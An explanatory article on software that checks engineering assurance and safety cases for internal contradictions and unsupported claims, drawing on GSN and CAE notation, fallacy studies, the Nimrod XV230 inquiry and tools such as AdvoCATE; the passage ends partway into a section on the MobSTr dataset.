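# Automated Detection of Internal Contradictions in AI Assurance Arguments

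## Assurance cases and how they are reviewed

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The builders of aircraft, railways, reactors, weapons and medical devices write assurance cases to persuade somebody else, usually a regulator, that a system is fit for its intended use. A large case can contain hundreds of claims from several authors, and two may conflict, or one may lack support, without anybody noticing. Automated detection of internal contradictions means using software to find these conflicts and unsupported claims.

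The British Ministry of Defence's online guidance for equipment projects, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), defines a safety case as arguing that a system is safe for "a given application in a given environment". The use has to be specified because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong one. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023), a paper on a checking tool of the same name, gives the example of house bricks. The ministry also separates the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it. The evidence may be stored in many different places, so a program that reads only the report may not have access to it.

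Two parties usually review an assurance case, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating that review. The organisation that develops the system prepares the case and reviews it first. A certification authority then decides whether to accept it, normally before the system enters service. That decision can have legal force. For example, a British offshore operator that converts an installation to production may not run it until the competent authority has accepted a safety case. Road vehicles are an exception, because the manufacturer itself declares that the vehicle meets the relevant safety standard (Denney and Pai, *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, 2022).

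The case also changes while people are reviewing it. Denney and Pai, who built assurance-case software at NASA, describe a preliminary case about the concept, an architectural case about the design, an implementation case before deployment and an operational case that engineers update while the system runs. Any revision can leave an old claim next to a new one that contradicts it.

### One argument in two notations

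*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s. Two notations for writing down the argument emerged in the 1990s: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard. Both produce a diagram with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, is the reference for GSN. In GSN, a goal states a claim, and a strategy describes the reasoning that links a goal to its subgoals. A solution points to an item of evidence, such as a test report. Context supplies background or defines a term. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the author's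 reason for a claim or strategy. SupportedBy arrows lead from goals down to solutions, while InContextOf arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

A shortened version of the standard's own example, a control system with three hazards, looks like this in GSN:

- Goal G1: The control system is acceptably safe to operate.
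  - InContextOf context C1: definition of the control system.
  - SupportedBy strategy S1: argument over each hazard on the list.
    - InContextOf assumption A1: The list contains every hazard.
    - SupportedBy goal G2: Hazard H1 cannot occur.
      - SupportedBy solution Sn1: formal verification (a mathematical proof about the design).
    - SupportedBy goal G3: The probability of hazard H2 is below one in a million per year.
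      - SupportedBy solution Sn2: fault tree analysis (a calculation of how component failures combine).
    - SupportedBy goal G4: The probability of hazard H3 is below one in a thousand per year.
      - SupportedBy solution Sn2 again.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, rewrote the same example as claims, assumptions and justifications, which carry over to CAE almost directly:

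- Claim: The control system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Argument: decomposition by hazard. The system is safe if each hazard is absent or rare enough for the harm it could do.
    - Side-claim: H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, and the worst harm from H2 and H3 stays within stated levels.
    - Subclaim: H1 cannot occur.
      - Argument: the proof covers the system as built.
        - Evidence: formal verification.
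    - Subclaim: The probability of H2 is below one in a million per year.
      - Argument: the fault tree uses credible failure rates.
        - Evidence: fault tree analysis.
    - Subclaim: The probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year, with the same argument and evidence.

A side-claim, which some authors call a side-warrant, is a statement that justifies why an argument step is valid. For example, an argument that a system is safe because three hazards have been addressed works only if there is no fourth hazard. In GSN, the author may state this as an assumption without supporting it. In CAE, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the side-claim like any other claim, so it needs its own evidence, such as a hazard analysis. A program that looks for unsupported claims would therefore report the missing evidence in the CAE version but not in the GSN version, although the engineering is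 identical.

GSN users may also leave out strategies and justifications that they consider obvious, but Rushby objects that different readers then fill the gap with different reasons. Drawing on work by the safety researcher Patrick Graydon, Rushby also lists three ways to read a context box such as C1. It may be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, additional information, or only an explanation of what "control system" means. If a maintenance record shows that the operator runs a modified system, the record contradicts the case on the first reading but not on the last, though it suggests that the case is about some other system.

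Contradictions are harder to spot when the conflicting statements are far apart. Under the Working Group's rules, a context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the box it is attached to, and authors need not repeat it. Nothing lower down should contradict the context, but a claim that does may be a dozen levels below, on another page, in a branch that a different team wrote.

The Object Management Group, an industry standards consortium, defined the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) as a common data model so that tools could exchange such arguments. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* translates GSN into SACM element by element. Goals, assumptions and justifications all become claims, each labelled "asserted", "assumed" or "axiomatic". An undeveloped goal is labelled "needs support". Solutions become references to engineering documents. A context box becomes an axiomatic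 claim if it holds an explanation and a reference if it points to a document, so the translator has to resolve part of the ambiguity that Graydon found. An automated checker can therefore handle several notations and distinguish a deliberate assumption from an unfinished claim. However, the text inside each box is still ordinary language, and SACM's labels do not show whether two sentences agree.

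### The four stages of review

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group divides the review of an argument into at least four steps, in order of both necessity and difficulty. It recommends stopping when a failure at one step would only cause problems at the next.

The first step is argument comprehension, in which the reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. In a prose document this can take a lot of searching, which reviewers call "industrial archaeology". In a GSN diagram the reviewer only has to check that the notation is used properly, for instance that a strategy box describes an approach and does not contain another claim. A program can check some of this by grammar, since a goal must be a full sentence and a solution must be a noun phrase. Recovering an argument from prose requires software that can process natural language.

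Well-formedness checks concern the structure of the argument. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, claims unsupported by argument or evidence, evidence with no clear role, and fragments that connect to nothing. This is the only step for which the Working Group suggests tool support. The suggestion is sound because all of these defects except evidence with no clear role are properties of a graph, and a computer can search a graph of any realistic size. A person still has to decide how to treat the results, since an early draft will have unfinished branches.

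At the expressive sufficiency stage, the reviewer judges whether the argument is written out fully enough for a reader to follow. A program can list every goal that has no strategy under it, but that list is a weak guide because strategies are optional in GSN and many steps are clear without one. Whether a reader needs the missing explanation depends on what that reader already knows.

Argument criticism and defeat is the hardest part. Most assurance arguments are inductive, meaning their premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, so the reviewer has to judge whether each argument is strong enough. The Working Group lists six things to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. Two pieces of evidence may look independent but rely on the same flawed model of the system, which is a dependency problem. Tests on an earlier version of the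 software may be weak evidence about the current one, which is a relevance problem. A program could catch the version mismatch if the documents carry version numbers, but the shared flawed model is much harder to catch because someone has to know that the model is flawed.

The control-system example shows that an argument can be structurally complete and still fail to persuade. The full version has a second branch, which argues that developers built the software to the appropriate safety integrity levels, a graded scale of development rigour. Every claim in that branch leads down to evidence, so a check of the diagram would find no missing support. Rushby still found the case unpersuasive, because nothing connected the software to the three hazards. In one repair, he moved the software claims beneath the fault tree analysis, as assumptions about failure rates. He added that the software might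 instead be a source of hazards, which would require a different case. The example gave too little information for him to decide which was right, so a checker could not have decided from the diagram either.

After these four steps the Working Group adds an audit of the evidence. If the claim is that engineers have closed every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer checks the log. A program with access to the log could at least count the hazards still open.

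This process has no separate step for comparing claims from distant branches of the argument. A careful reviewer might notice a contradiction while criticising the argument, but only if they remember one claim when they reach the other.

### The size of real cases

Assurance cases can be so long that they are hard to check from memory. A typical air traffic control case may run to over 500 pages and 400 referenced documents. Chen and colleagues take these figures from Lewis's *Safety Case Development as an Information Modelling Problem* (2009), a paper on the difficulty of managing such cases as documents. Even a preliminary case for airport surface surveillance fills 200 pages, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024).

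The best public example of an assurance case's size comes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) built a case for the system that protects the collider from its own beams. It has 506 nodes (claims and other elements) and covers only one of the two main hazards, yet they call it medium-sized by industrial standards. A reviewer who compared every node with every other would have to check 127,765 pairs. This is only a rough measure of the work, because many pairs would be obviously irrelevant and some contradictions involve three or more statements.

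The risk that assessors miss loopholes is a stronger argument for automation than cost. Chen and colleagues regard finding every loophole in a large case as the assessor's main challenge. The cost of writing a case can be small compared with that of the system it covers. Viger and colleagues put the effort of writing theirs at 91.9 days, for a protection system that cost roughly 200 million dollars. A case's size also affects how well researchers can test a checker. Companies keep most real cases confidential, and Viger and colleagues note that researchers tend to evaluate their tools on showcase examples that differ significantly from industrial ones.

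### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way of writing CAE cases. They want argument steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the subclaims and side-claims together guarantee the claim above. Where a step is not deductive, the author must acknowledge the gap in the case. A tool can mark the gap with a placeholder side-claim that has no evidence and so keeps showing up as unsupported. Authors must also search for defeaters, which are stated doubts about the case, and record how they dealt with each one. The case justifies belief in its conclusion once they have done this and no credible doubt remains that would change the result. Assurance 2.0 helps a checker because reasoning that authors usually leave implicit appears as text in the diagram.

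Evidence has to meet a stricter test as well. It must discriminate between a claim and its negation, and Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value near zero means the evidence is about equally likely either way. Their example is a test oracle (a means of judging whether a test passed) that engineers had validated against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, good results on the old version are no evidence about the changed requirements, and the measure is zero. In most cases they advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. A person therefore still has to make the judgement, even though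 any program could compute the formula.

A frontier AI safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that one of the most capable general-purpose models is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to such cases. It uses the rule that an unresolved doubt leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported.

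## What counts as a contradiction or an unsupported claim

An internal contradiction is a set of statements in one assurance case that cannot all be true together, given stated background rules. Write $C$ for the statements and $B$ for the background rules, which are general facts and definitions that the people using the case accept. $C$ is contradictory relative to $B$ when the two together entail a falsehood:

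$$C \cup B \models \bot$$

Here $\models$ means "entails", and $\bot$ stands for a statement that is false in every situation, such as "the valve is open and not open". The rules in $B$ must be consistent with each other, because otherwise every case would count as contradictory.

Sometimes $B$ can be empty. "Hazard H1 cannot occur" and "hazard H1 can occur" conflict by their form alone, whatever H1 is. But engineers seldom write a sentence and its exact negation in the same case. A more realistic pair is "the system has no vulnerabilities" and "the system has residual security risks". As they stand, the two are logically compatible, since they use different words and nothing connects a vulnerability with a risk. The conflict appears only with a background rule:

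1. The system has no vulnerabilities (from $C$).
2. The system has at least one residual security risk (from $C$).
3. Every security risk to a system comes from a vulnerability in it (from $B$).
4. By 2 and 3 the system has a vulnerability, which contradicts 1.

A security engineer might reject rule 3, because an employee with legitimate access can leak data without exploiting any flaw in the software. Without that rule, the pair is consistent. A checker (any program that looks for defects in a case) should therefore list the rules it used to find each contradiction, so that readers can dispute them.

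*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives the example of a safety case that claims all aircrew are qualified. Training units, however, have to fly with crew members who are not yet qualified. If those crew members count as aircrew, a safety case that covers a training unit would contradict its own description of the unit by making this claim. The manual suggests a weaker claim, that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from qualified instructors.

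A definition in $B$ can also remove an apparent conflict. "The aircraft is acceptably safe" and "some risk remains" are consistent under the manual's definition, by which an aircraft is acceptably safe if the responsible duty holder has confirmed that all risks are as low as reasonably practicable and that the remaining risk is tolerable. The statements conflict if "safe" is taken to mean free of risk, so a checker without the manual's definition would raise false alarms in almost every case.

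$C$ should contain everything the author asserts or relies on, including assumptions, context and the content of cited evidence. It should leave out defeaters, because an author who records a doubt such as "the sensor fails in rain" in order to answer it is not asserting that doubt.

To contradict each other, two statements must also be about the same thing in the same conditions. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, write each statement in the form "object O satisfies property P in environment E". "The drone is stable in light wind" and "the drone is unstable in a storm" differ in E, so they do not contradict each other.

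Three claims can contradict each other even when any two of them are compatible. For example, an argument might claim that a valve takes two seconds to close after a pump fails, that a tank bursts one second after the pump fails, and that the valve always closes before the tank bursts.

### Defects that are not contradictions

A false claim is one that does not match the world. A case can contain many false claims without any contradictions, as long as those claims agree with each other. When statements do contradict each other, at least one of them or one of the rules must be false, but logic alone does not identify which. To find a false claim, a checker would need information from outside the argument, such as test results or maintenance records.

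An unsupported claim may well be true. The simplest kind has no argument or evidence beneath it, and to find it a checker needs only the diagram and a way to recognise claims deliberately left as assumptions. It is harder to detect a claim whose evidence does not bear on it. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found an example in a European proposal to let aircraft fly closer together vertically. The claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Four premises supported it, but three of them stated only that some aspect of the training had been specified, which does not show that the training was well designed. The claim looks well supported in the diagram, so a checker would have to know what makes a training design valid to see the problem. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez,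 in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, likewise say that arguing that developers followed the process in a standard cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient.

A circular argument is consistent, so a consistency test won't detect it. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give the example of arguing that a system is safe because its process meets a standard, and that the process meets the standard because the system is safe. A program can find such a loop in the argument's diagram, but if the argument's author repeats the conclusion in different words lower down, the program has to recognise that the two sentences mean the same thing.

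A term can also change meaning partway through an argument, which logicians call equivocation. Yuan and colleagues mention "safety", "reliability" and "dependability", which some authors use interchangeably, but an infusion pump that reliably delivers the wrong dose is not safe. Because the word stays the same when its meaning changes, a consistency checker may report a conflict between compatible sentences or accept an invalid argument. The checker needs the definition that applies at each use. Yuan and colleagues propose a separate logical symbol for each property, which forces the translator to choose a meaning. If the translator picks the wrong symbol, the shift disappears from the formal version, and a program checking that version will not find it.

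A mismatch of context occurs when a claim and its evidence concern different systems or conditions, even though both may be correct. The military manual warns that even "the air system" can be unclear. Aircraft in one fleet may carry different modifications, and a capability such as air-to-air refuelling may require extra crew training. Test results from an unmodified aircraft don't contradict a claim about a modified one, but they may not support it either. A checker would need the configuration, use and environment behind every claim and piece of evidence. It would also need to identify which differences matter, since some, such as a new coat of paint, probably don't.

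Finally, a claim can be merely doubtful. A Swiss safety case for burying radioactive waste in a rock formation called Opalinus Clay includes the claim that the site can meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. The analysis is based on the assumption that anyone who disturbs the site will have present-day technology or moderate improvements on it. Greenwell and colleagues point out that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant, but they admit that it is hard to see how anybody could avoid the assumption. Nothing in the safety case contradicts the assumption. A checker could list it, but judging how likely it is to fail, and how much that would matter, requires knowledge that perhaps nobody has.

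### The safe-driver example

Murugesan and colleagues illustrate several of these defects with a case from the NASA researcher Michael Holloway. Jon is a teenager too young to drive. Tim, a college student the family knows, has offered to drive Jon to a football game in his own car, and Jon's father has to decide whether to allow it. The top claim of the case is "Tim is a safe driver". One of the claims beneath it is that Tim has not been in any accidents, and the evidence includes testimonials about his driving.

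Suppose a testimonial praises Tim's driving but mentions a minor road incident that never reached the motor vehicle department's records. Under the rule that a minor road incident counts as an accident, the testimonial contradicts the case's own claim that Tim has had no accidents. If Jon's father doesn't think a scraped bumper is an accident, there is no contradiction, although he might still want to hear about it. The author cannot easily dismiss the testimonial, because the case relies on it to show that Tim drives well. The author could instead claim only that Tim has no *recorded* accidents, which is consistent with the testimonial but less reassuring. A checker would have to read the testimonial itself, not just a box labelled "testimonials", to find the conflict.

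Tim's licence might also come from a different state from the one where the game takes place. Murugesan and colleagues treat this as evidence from the wrong environment. That makes it a mismatch of context rather than a contradiction, since Tim can hold a licence from one state and drive in another. It may not be much of a defect either. American states generally honour each other's licences, so the difference would matter only if, say, Tim learned to drive somewhere warm and the game is in a snowstorm. A checker that compared only the names of the states would flag the difference even when it didn't matter.

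The case leaves out a whole line of argument, the condition of the car, although no two statements conflict and every claim in the diagram may have evidence beneath it. Bad brakes could put Jon in danger even if Tim is a safe *driver*, and Jon's safety is what his father wants to know about. The case therefore depends on an unwritten side-claim that a safe driver is enough for a safe trip. If the author wrote it down, it would be a fairly obvious unsupported claim. While it stays unwritten, a checker can detect the gap only if it has a list of what a case about a car journey should cover.

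### Fallacies in three real safety cases

A study by Greenwell and colleagues at the University of Virginia and NASA gives some idea of how often reasoning defects occur in practice. The researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that a nonspecialist could follow. Two of them read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

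The reviewers counted 29 fallacies in the vertical separation case, 2 in the Opalinus Clay case and 14 in a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace. The counts of 29 and 14 are high for such short texts, since the reviewers read only nine pages of diagrams in the vertical separation case and two in the airspace case. But the 29 overstates the variety of mistakes. In 16 of them, the argument used the wrong reasons to support a claim, and all but one of those came from a single repeated inference. Counting that inference once reduces the 29 to 15. Unclear or misleading language accounted for 10 of the 45 fallacies across the three cases.

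Greenwell and colleagues then compared what they had found with five general lists of fallacies and produced a taxonomy of 33, in eight groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The claim is among its own premises, or a definition makes it trivially true | Circular argument, circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts from a weak claim | Irrelevant premise, verbose argument |
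| Fallacious appeals | An irrelevant authority, idea or comparison serves as evidence | Appeals to common practice, to improper or anonymous authority, to money and to novelty; association fallacy; genetic fallacy |
| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses probability or statistics | Faith in probability, gambler's fallacy, insufficient sample size, pseudo-precision, unrepresentative sample |
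| Unsupported assertions | A claim has no evidence | Arguing from ignorance, unjustified comparison, unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | A claim holds in some circumstances, but nothing shows that it holds in general | False dichotomy, damning the alternatives, treating correlation as causation, destroying the rule or the exception |
| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | Fallacious composition and its converse, fallacious division; oversimplification; ignoring available counter-evidence; a general fallacy with the same name as the group |
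| Linguistic fallacies | Wording leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion | Ambiguity, equivocation, suppressed quantification, vacuous explanation, vagueness |

Internal contradiction is not on the list. Greenwell and colleagues left out the fallacies of formal logic because people can write purely deductive arguments in a formal language and check them mechanically. The closest entry is ignoring available counter-evidence, where an argument fails to address evidence that refutes it. Tim's testimonial would fit there. The counts therefore show that faulty reasoning was common in these cases, but not how often real cases contradict themselves.

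Some of the fallacies do suggest a simple automatic check. In the airspace case, both reviewers objected to fallacious composition, in which arguments inferred the safety of the whole from the safety of its parts without considering what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another in the next region. Yuan and colleagues propose that when a program finds such an argument, it should search for a statement about interactions between the parts and report a defect if there is none. This check would have caught the missing handovers, but it would not show whether such a statement was true, and an author could pass it by adding one line.

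The reviewers often disagreed. According to the published tallies, only 8 of the 45 fallacies were marked by both. In the vertical separation case, each reported two instances of unclear language, with no overlap. Part of the gap arose because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. Still, if two trained reviewers reading a few pages find mostly different defects, a checker that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong.

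### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel met a hot air duct in a bay of the lower fuselage. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government commissioned an independent inquiry under the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

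The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the resulting paperwork described the aircraft as "safe". Yet BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both.

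"The aircraft is safe" and "H73 is open" could both be true, because a hazard that nobody has finished assessing may turn out to be harmless. On this reading, the first statement was unsupported rather than contradicted. However, the inquiry also found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly and that the customer could sign it off. If $B$ includes the rule that a military safety case must identify, assess and mitigate potentially catastrophic hazards, which was its purpose, then "the task is complete" contradicts "40% of the hazards are open".

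A program or a person could have found this conflict by counting entries in the hazard log, provided somebody had put the statement of completeness in writing. According to the executive summary, QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports, and the project team did not read them carefully. The summary also says that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Greenwell and colleagues had assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception and had removed deceptive fallacies from their taxonomy. The Nimrod inquiry's findings suggest that a checker should work from the original log rather than from what the developer presents.

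The wording of the top claim also affects what a checker can verify. Haddon-Cave warns against claiming that engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards when the claim only refers to a hazard log that is less clear-cut. He agrees with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at York, that engineers should use a safety case to argue that the risks are under control and to indicate where more work is needed. The argument can then include open hazards, and a checker can compare them with those in the log.

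The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". After that, the hazard no longer conflicted with the statement that the aircraft was safe, so a consistency check would have passed it even though a false claim remained. Army Technology reported evidence from the project team's leader, who said that the assessment had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A checker would have needed the aircraft's history to question that grade. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a duct in the same hot air system ruptured on another Nimrod. The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. Comparing its existing claims would not have revealed this omission, because none of them covered it.

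## Checking the argument diagram and its links to engineering documents

The simplest checkers examine only how the parts of an argument connect, not the wording of its claims. *Automated Assurance Cases Why and How*, a set of slides, describes this as formalising an argument's "scaffolding" rather than its language. In a GSN case, the scaffolding is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node has an identifier, a type such as goal or solution, and some text.

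The battery case below, adapted from a smaller example by Denney and Pai, has five structural defects.

| Row | Identifier | Type | Text | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1 | Goal | The battery system tolerates failures acceptably. | Row 2 |
| 2 | S1 | Strategy | Argument over each failure mode | Rows 3, 4, 6 and 7 |
| 3 | G2 | Goal | Short circuits cannot occur in the battery. | Row 7 |
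| 4 | G3 | Goal | The design keeps overheating under control. | Row 5 |
| 5 | G4 | Goal | The spare battery survives if the main one overheats. | Row 4 |
| 6 | G5 | Goal | Short circuits occur in the battery, but the fuse makes them harmless. | None |
| 7 | Sn1 | Solution | Short circuit analysis | None |
| 8 | Sn1 | Solution | Heat test report | None |

A program can find all five in a few steps:

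1. **Duplicate identifiers.** The program reads each node once and stores its identifier in a lookup table. If the identifier is already there, it reports a duplicate. Here rows 7 and 8 are both Sn1, so a reviewer who writes "Sn1 is out of date" could mean either document.
2. **Forbidden links.** The program compares every arrow with a list of permitted pairs. Under the rules of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a goal may point to a goal, strategy or solution for support, but a strategy may point only to goals. The arrow from S1 to the short circuit analysis breaks this rule, because it brings in evidence without stating what the evidence shows.
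3. **Loops.** The program counts the arrows entering each node. It then repeatedly removes any node that no arrow enters, together with the arrows leaving it. Rows 1 and 8 go first, then row 2, then rows 3 and 6, and finally row 7. Rows 4 and 5 remain because each has an arrow from the other, so G3 and G4 support each other in a circle. In a larger case, nodes below a loop would remain too, and the program would trace arrows backwards from one of them until it came to the same node twice.
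4. **Goals without support.** Working upwards from the bottom, the program marks every solution as supported. It marks a goal or strategy as supported if it has at least one supporting node and all its supporting nodes are themselves supported. G2 passes. G5 fails because it has nothing beneath it, and S1 and G1 fail because they depend on G5. G3 and G4 fail as well, since their loop never reaches evidence. A cruder test, which only asked whether each goal had an arrow leaving it, would have passed them both.
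5. **Unattached nodes.** Starting from the top goal, the program follows every arrow and notes which nodes it reaches. It never reaches row 8, so the heat test report plays no part in the argument.

Each step handles every node and arrow at most a fixed number of times, so the running time for a case with $n$ nodes and $m$ arrows is $O(n+m)$. A case twice as large takes about twice as long. A laptop would check even the Large Hadron Collider case in far less than a second.

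An engineer could repair the battery case in a few minutes. They would label the heat test report Sn2, use it to support G4, and delete the arrow from G4 back to G3. They would also delete the arrow from S1 to the short circuit analysis and add a fuse test report, Sn3, beneath G5. The case would then pass all five checks.

### AdvoCATE and ATTEST

AdvoCATE, the tool that Denney and Pai built at NASA, runs structural checks whenever the user saves a diagram. It highlights the faulty nodes and lists the problems in a panel. Users can set each check to produce an error or a warning, or switch it off. Loops, duplicate identifiers and extra top-level goals normally produce errors, while a node with two parents or a goal that points directly to another goal produces only a warning.

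The GSN standard permits direct links between goals and shared evidence, although both trigger warnings. Denney and Pai start from a stricter definition, in which a strategy must explain every step between goals and separate goals cannot share evidence, but they acknowledge that real cases often break these rules. The repaired battery case would still get a warning for the arrow from G3 to G4. Two correct checkers can therefore disagree about the same diagram if they follow different conventions.

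AdvoCATE has a language for writing properties to verify, and the tool produces a counterexample when one fails. Denney and Pai give two examples of properties that users might want to verify, that every claim leads to evidence and that certain claims have two independent lines of support. The tool's standing checks do not include the first.

Users can also attach data to a node, such as a risk rating of "catastrophic" and "extremely improbable". A query could then show only the goals about catastrophic hazards that still lack evidence. AdvoCATE computes metrics, such as how far engineers have broken down the top-level claims into claims about components, which helps to show whether a case is ready for a design review. A high score means that the branches exist, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning in them.

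Patterns prevent some structural defects. A pattern is a template argument with blanks, which AdvoCATE fills from a table. For example, each hazard in a hazard table gets its own branch, with goals for its causes and the safety requirements that address them. Denney and Pai's colleagues generated an argument of over two thousand nodes this way, covering more than five hundred requirements for a twin-engine aircraft. If a requirement changes, engineers can generate the argument again instead of searching for every place that mentions it.

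However, the program copies whatever is in its table, including any errors. In Denney and Pai's example about an unmanned aircraft called Swift, the hazard table includes requirement RF.166, that all fasteners have locking mechanisms. The table used to fill in the pattern lists it as RG.166, and so does the finished argument. This is probably a typing error in the paper, but it shows that a well-formed argument can cite a requirement that does not exist.

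ATTEST, a framework that Ul Muram and Javed presented in 2023, uses natural language processing to help review and update assurance arguments. By processing the text, a checker can apply GSN's grammar rules as well as its rules about arrows. For example, it could flag the solution box Sn2 for containing the sentence "The heat tests prove that the spare battery survives", but it could not determine from grammar alone whether the heat tests prove this.

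### Links to hazard lists and system models

A program can catch a slip like RG.166 if the node links to the requirement rather than only naming it. In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues propose special GSN nodes that link to engineers' models of hazards, requirements and system design. Their example is a system that drives a car through intersections.

One of these nodes is a strategy that argues over every hazard in a particular list. Each goal beneath it must link to one hazard and claim that engineers have reduced its risk. Let $H$ be the set of hazards now in the list and $R$ the set to which the goals link. A checker then needs only two set differences:

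$$H \setminus R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \setminus H$$

The set $H \setminus R$ contains the listed hazards that the argument leaves out. If a safety engineer adds a hazard to the list, it appears in this set and triggers a warning. The set $R \setminus H$ contains hazards that are still in the argument although somebody has deleted them from the list. Neither set will include a hazard that nobody thought of, since it would be missing from both the list and the argument.

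Cârlan and colleagues define other, similar checks. A claim about one requirement may support a claim about another only if the requirements model also connects the two. Each verification result records whether the test succeeded and whether the result is still current, so a design change can mark old evidence as out of date. A change in the conditions in which the car may drive itself raises the question of whether the system is still safe in the new ones, and the checker flags this. These checks work only for the parts of a case that use the special nodes, and a human reviewer must still check ordinary free-text claims. The intersection system is only an illustration, so it gives no estimate of how many inconsistencies the checks would miss in practice.

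A warning shows only that a claim may have become false. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* distinguishes a change's potential effects from its actual effects. The tool it describes, ExplicitCase, marks the nodes that a change might affect, and a safety engineer decides which of them need attention. If an engineer fitted the battery with a better fuse, G5 would need another look, and so might every claim above it. Since every supporting claim leads to the top claim, a tool that marked everything above a change would flag the top claim almost every time.

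Some claims are precise enough for a program to test them against the design. Björnander, Land and colleagues, in *A Method to Formally Evaluate Safety Case Arguments against a System Architecture*, attach a true-or-false expression to a goal and evaluate it on a model of the system's components. One goal in their example requires an airbag to inflate within 50 milliseconds of a sensor detecting a collision. If $P$ is the set of paths from any pressure sensor to any inflator, and $t(c)$ is the reaction time of component $c$, the condition is:

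$$\max_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in p} t(c) \le 50$$

In the model, the pressure sensor reacts in 5 milliseconds. If the control unit takes 20 milliseconds and the slowest inflator takes 15, the total is 40. If a supplier then replaces the control unit with one that takes 35, the total rises to 55, and the tool reports a mismatch between the safety case and the design without anyone having to remember that the case mentions the control unit.

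The weak point is the link between a goal's sentence and its formula. In Björnander and colleagues' text, G2 is the goal about inflation time and G3 is about MISRA-C, a set of rules for safer programming, but the input file attaches the timing formula to G3 and the MISRA-C formula to G2. The tool reported that both goals were satisfied, so the swap was not visible in its output. If the timing test had failed, the tool would have reported the failure under G3, the MISRA-C goal.

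The tool's arithmetic also needs checking. According to a footnote, its sum function removes duplicate values from a list before adding them. If this applies to the reaction times along a path, two components that take 5 milliseconds each would add only 5 milliseconds to the total, and the tool could pass an airbag that is too slow.

Björnander and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their tool cannot detect when part of the argument refers to a recently removed component, which is the kind of broken link that Cârlan and colleagues look for. The formula treats reaction times as exact, though they may come from measurements that hold only in some conditions. The model can also become out of date as the real system changes. They think claims about measurable properties are easy to formalise, but claims based on a component's service record are harder. Judging whether the evidence is good enough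 still requires human insight.

Writing these formulas also takes skills that many safety engineers lack. *Automated model based assurance case management using constrained natural language* addresses this with a restricted form of English, which a program converts into checks on engineering models. Its case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle. A rule in readable English might have made the swapped airbag goals easier to spot.

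### The MobSTr study

Many engineering documents are ordinary prose, with no model for a program to query. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *Detecting inconsistencies of safety artifacts with Natural Language Processing*, Huang (2021) tried to find inconsistencies in such text using MobSTr, a dataset of linked safety documents from the PANORAMA research project. In MobSTr, the effect of a component failure links to a hazard, the hazard to a safety goal, and the goal to one or more safety requirements.

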